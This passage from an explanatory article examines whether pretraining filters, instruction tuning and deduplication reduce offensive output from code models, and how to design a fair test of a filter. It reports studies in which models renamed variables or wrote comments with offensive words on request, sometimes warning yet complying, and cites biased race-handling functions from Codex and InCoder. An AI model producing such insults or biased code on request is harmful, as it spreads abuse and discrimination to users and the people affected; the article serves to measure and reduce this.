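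Even a clear difference between these models would not be evidence that filtering works, because they also differ in size, training text and much else. CodeGen had the lowest rates although its training text included the Pile's profanity. The ranking also depends on the test. StereoSet measures how often a model chooses a stereotyped completion of a sentence over an anti-stereotyped one, and a model with no preference would score 50 per cent. StarCoderBase had the lowest score at 55.5 per cent, followed by CodeGen at 61.3 and LLaMA at 63.4.

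Another problem is that the prompts are ordinary prose. About a fifth of StarCoderBase's training tokens came from sources with a lot of natural language, such as documentation, web pages and GitHub issues, and a half-finished news sentence is more like those sources than like a program. The responses therefore mainly reflect what the model learned from prose. The benchmark doesn't test the places in code where an annoyed programmer would explain a workaround or name a variable, so a model's score may not predict whether it writes rude comments or names like `stupid_flag`.

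### Does later training matter more?

Meta's results for Code Llama suggest that instruction tuning can reduce toxic prose far more than any pretraining filter has. Meta built Code Llama by further training its general model, Llama 2, on code. It tested the models with ToxiGen, a set of hostile and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups, and used a classifier to judge the models' responses. The table gives the percentage judged toxic.

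| Parameters | Llama 2, base | Code Llama, base | Code Llama, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 22.64% | 0.04% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 22.45% | 0.01% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 17.62% | 0.00% |

The extra training on code changed the rates only modestly, which fits OpenAI's experience with Codex. Instruction tuning, which included examples of safe answers to hostile prompts, brought the rates almost to zero. Developers of text models had to remove about 40 per cent of their training text to halve the rate of toxic output for harmless prompts. For a finished assistant answering in prose, later training probably matters more than a filter like IBM's, but people who download a base model don't get the benefit of that training.

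Instruction-tuned models are less reliable when a user asks for offensive text inside a program. In *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to edit harmless Java programs so that a name or comment contained a harmful word or phrase. On average, the models did so without warning the user in 65.9 per cent of cases for names and 66.9 per cent for comments. For the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, the figures were 38 and 54 per cent. This was presumably the instruction-tuned version, since the researchers required models that could follow instructions. That version had scored 0.04 per cent on ToxiGen.

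The models refused with a warning in 20.5 per cent of cases involving comments but only 7.5 per cent of those involving names. Some gave a warning but still complied. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder renamed a variable to `fatAss` when asked, but added that offensive names are not recommended.

A later test included a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Tan, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Think Before You Code*, took 164 ordinary Python tasks and added an instruction to rename the function's first parameter to one of five extremely offensive words, making 820 prompts. They also tried three additions to the prompt. The table shows how often the models wrote a correct program containing the offensive word, calculated as the rate of all correct programs minus the rate of programs that were both correct and clean.

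| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 74% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 70% | 76% |
| A reminder to replace offensive code | 59% | 53% |
| A required safety check and code review, with an example | 23% | 6% |

The last method made the model write down, before writing any code, whether the request contained anything harmful and how it would deal with it. This made the prompts 4.4 times as long but did not stop GPT-5.4-mini from solving the tasks. The GPT models in these tests were small, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

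A pretraining filter probably would not have changed these results much. The user supplies the offensive word, so a model can copy it from the prompt even if it never saw the word in training. The tests measure whether a model obeys a bad request, while IBM's filter is more likely to affect what a model writes unprompted.

### Much-copied files

A model can also produce an offensive comment by quoting a much-copied file, as Copilot did with the routine from Quake III Arena. In its 2021 trial, GitHub found that Copilot typically quoted near the top of a file, where it had little context. It once suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

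A keyword threshold offers little protection against this. Suppose a popular file contains one expletive and 500 projects include a copy. A filter that allows a few hits per file keeps all 500. Removing exact duplicates leaves one copy, and every passage that Copilot quoted in the trial had at least ten, so deduplication should reduce this kind of output more than the HAP filter does. This is an inference from GitHub's counts, because GitHub did not compare models trained with and without duplicates.

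Deduplication works less well when programmers copy only part of a file. If two files have the same number of fragments and share a proportion s of them, their Jaccard similarity is s / (2 − s). They must therefore share about 82 per cent of their fragments to reach IBM's cut-off of 0.7. A 20-line routine pasted into 500 otherwise different files of a thousand lines would remain in all of them. A developer could look for repeated passages instead of repeated files, and check the most common ones for offensive words.

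Quotation probably accounts for very little offensive output. About one in 11,000 suggestions in GitHub's trial was a quotation, and there is no reason to think many of those were offensive. But a quotation from a famous file is easy to recognize and share, which makes it more of a problem for a company's reputation than for most users.

### How to test a filter on code

A proper test would train at least three code models that differ only in their data. One would be trained on all the files, one on the files that pass the HAP filter, and one on a corpus from which the same number of tokens had been removed at random. The third model would show whether any change comes from having less data. All three datasets should be drawn from the same deduplicated files, and the models should be given the same prompts.

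The number of prompts depends on how often the unfiltered model writes something offensive (p₁) and how often the filtered one does (p₂). Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that does not exist and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. Each model then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent responses, one for each prompt. The middle row of this table uses StarCoderBase's rate on the word list.

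| Rate without the filter | Prompts to detect a halving | Prompts to detect a one-fifth reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430 | 3,200 |
| 1.12% | 4,200 | 31,000 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 350,000 |

The StarCoder test's 10,000 prompts could detect a halving from 1.12 per cent, but not a reduction of one-fifth, which is close to what C4's word list achieved on web text. The lightest filters on web text changed the rate by at most 6 per cent, and detecting a 6 per cent reduction from StarCoder's baseline would take about 370,000 prompts per model.

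Generating 31,000 responses of 128 tokens each takes little compute, since they total only about 4 million tokens. Training the models takes far more. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, and using more prompts does not fix that. Training several small models on each version of the data would therefore be more informative than training one large one.

The prompts should resemble the places where programmers express annoyance or describe people. Some could be real files that stop in the middle of a comment, such as "this workaround is only here because". Others could show a code change and the start of a frustrated commit message, such as "revert this again, because". Each file could appear in two versions, one with polite earlier comments and one with exasperated ones. OpenAI found that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and a model may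 pick up a file's tone in the same way.

A third group could ask for functions that handle personal attributes. When OpenAI gave Codex the opening `def race(x):`, several completions offered only "white", "black" or "none". *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) shows a function by Codex that treats Asian people as sick and one by another model, InCoder, that treats Black people as sick. Researchers could run each function on pairs of invented people who differ in only one attribute. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for how common bias is in generated functions and a measure of how much each attribute contributes to it. A keyword filter would probably not improve these results, because a function can be biased without containing any listed word.

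Provocative prompts elicit offensive text more often, so a test needs fewer samples, but the results overstate how often users would see such text. The test should also include ordinary files cut off at random points to estimate the rate in normal use.

The researchers should score only the comments, names and strings in the responses, because Sarker and colleagues found that snippets of code caused several of the toxicity detectors' mistakes. The word list used for scoring should differ from the filter's, because a model might avoid the filtered words but still produce other insults.

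People should then read the flagged responses. In *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of bug reports, two detectors both flagged 148 discussions as containing toxic comments, but human raters confirmed only 81. If 1.12 per cent of responses were flagged, 31,000 prompts would produce about 350 flagged responses per model, which a few people could read in a day.

The readers should count swearing separately from attacks on people. About 22 per cent of the pull-request comments that Sarker and colleagues judged toxic contained insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity. If the same share held for a model's toxic responses, such attacks would appear in about 0.25 per cent of all its responses, and detecting a drop by half would take around 19,000 prompts per model instead of 4,200.
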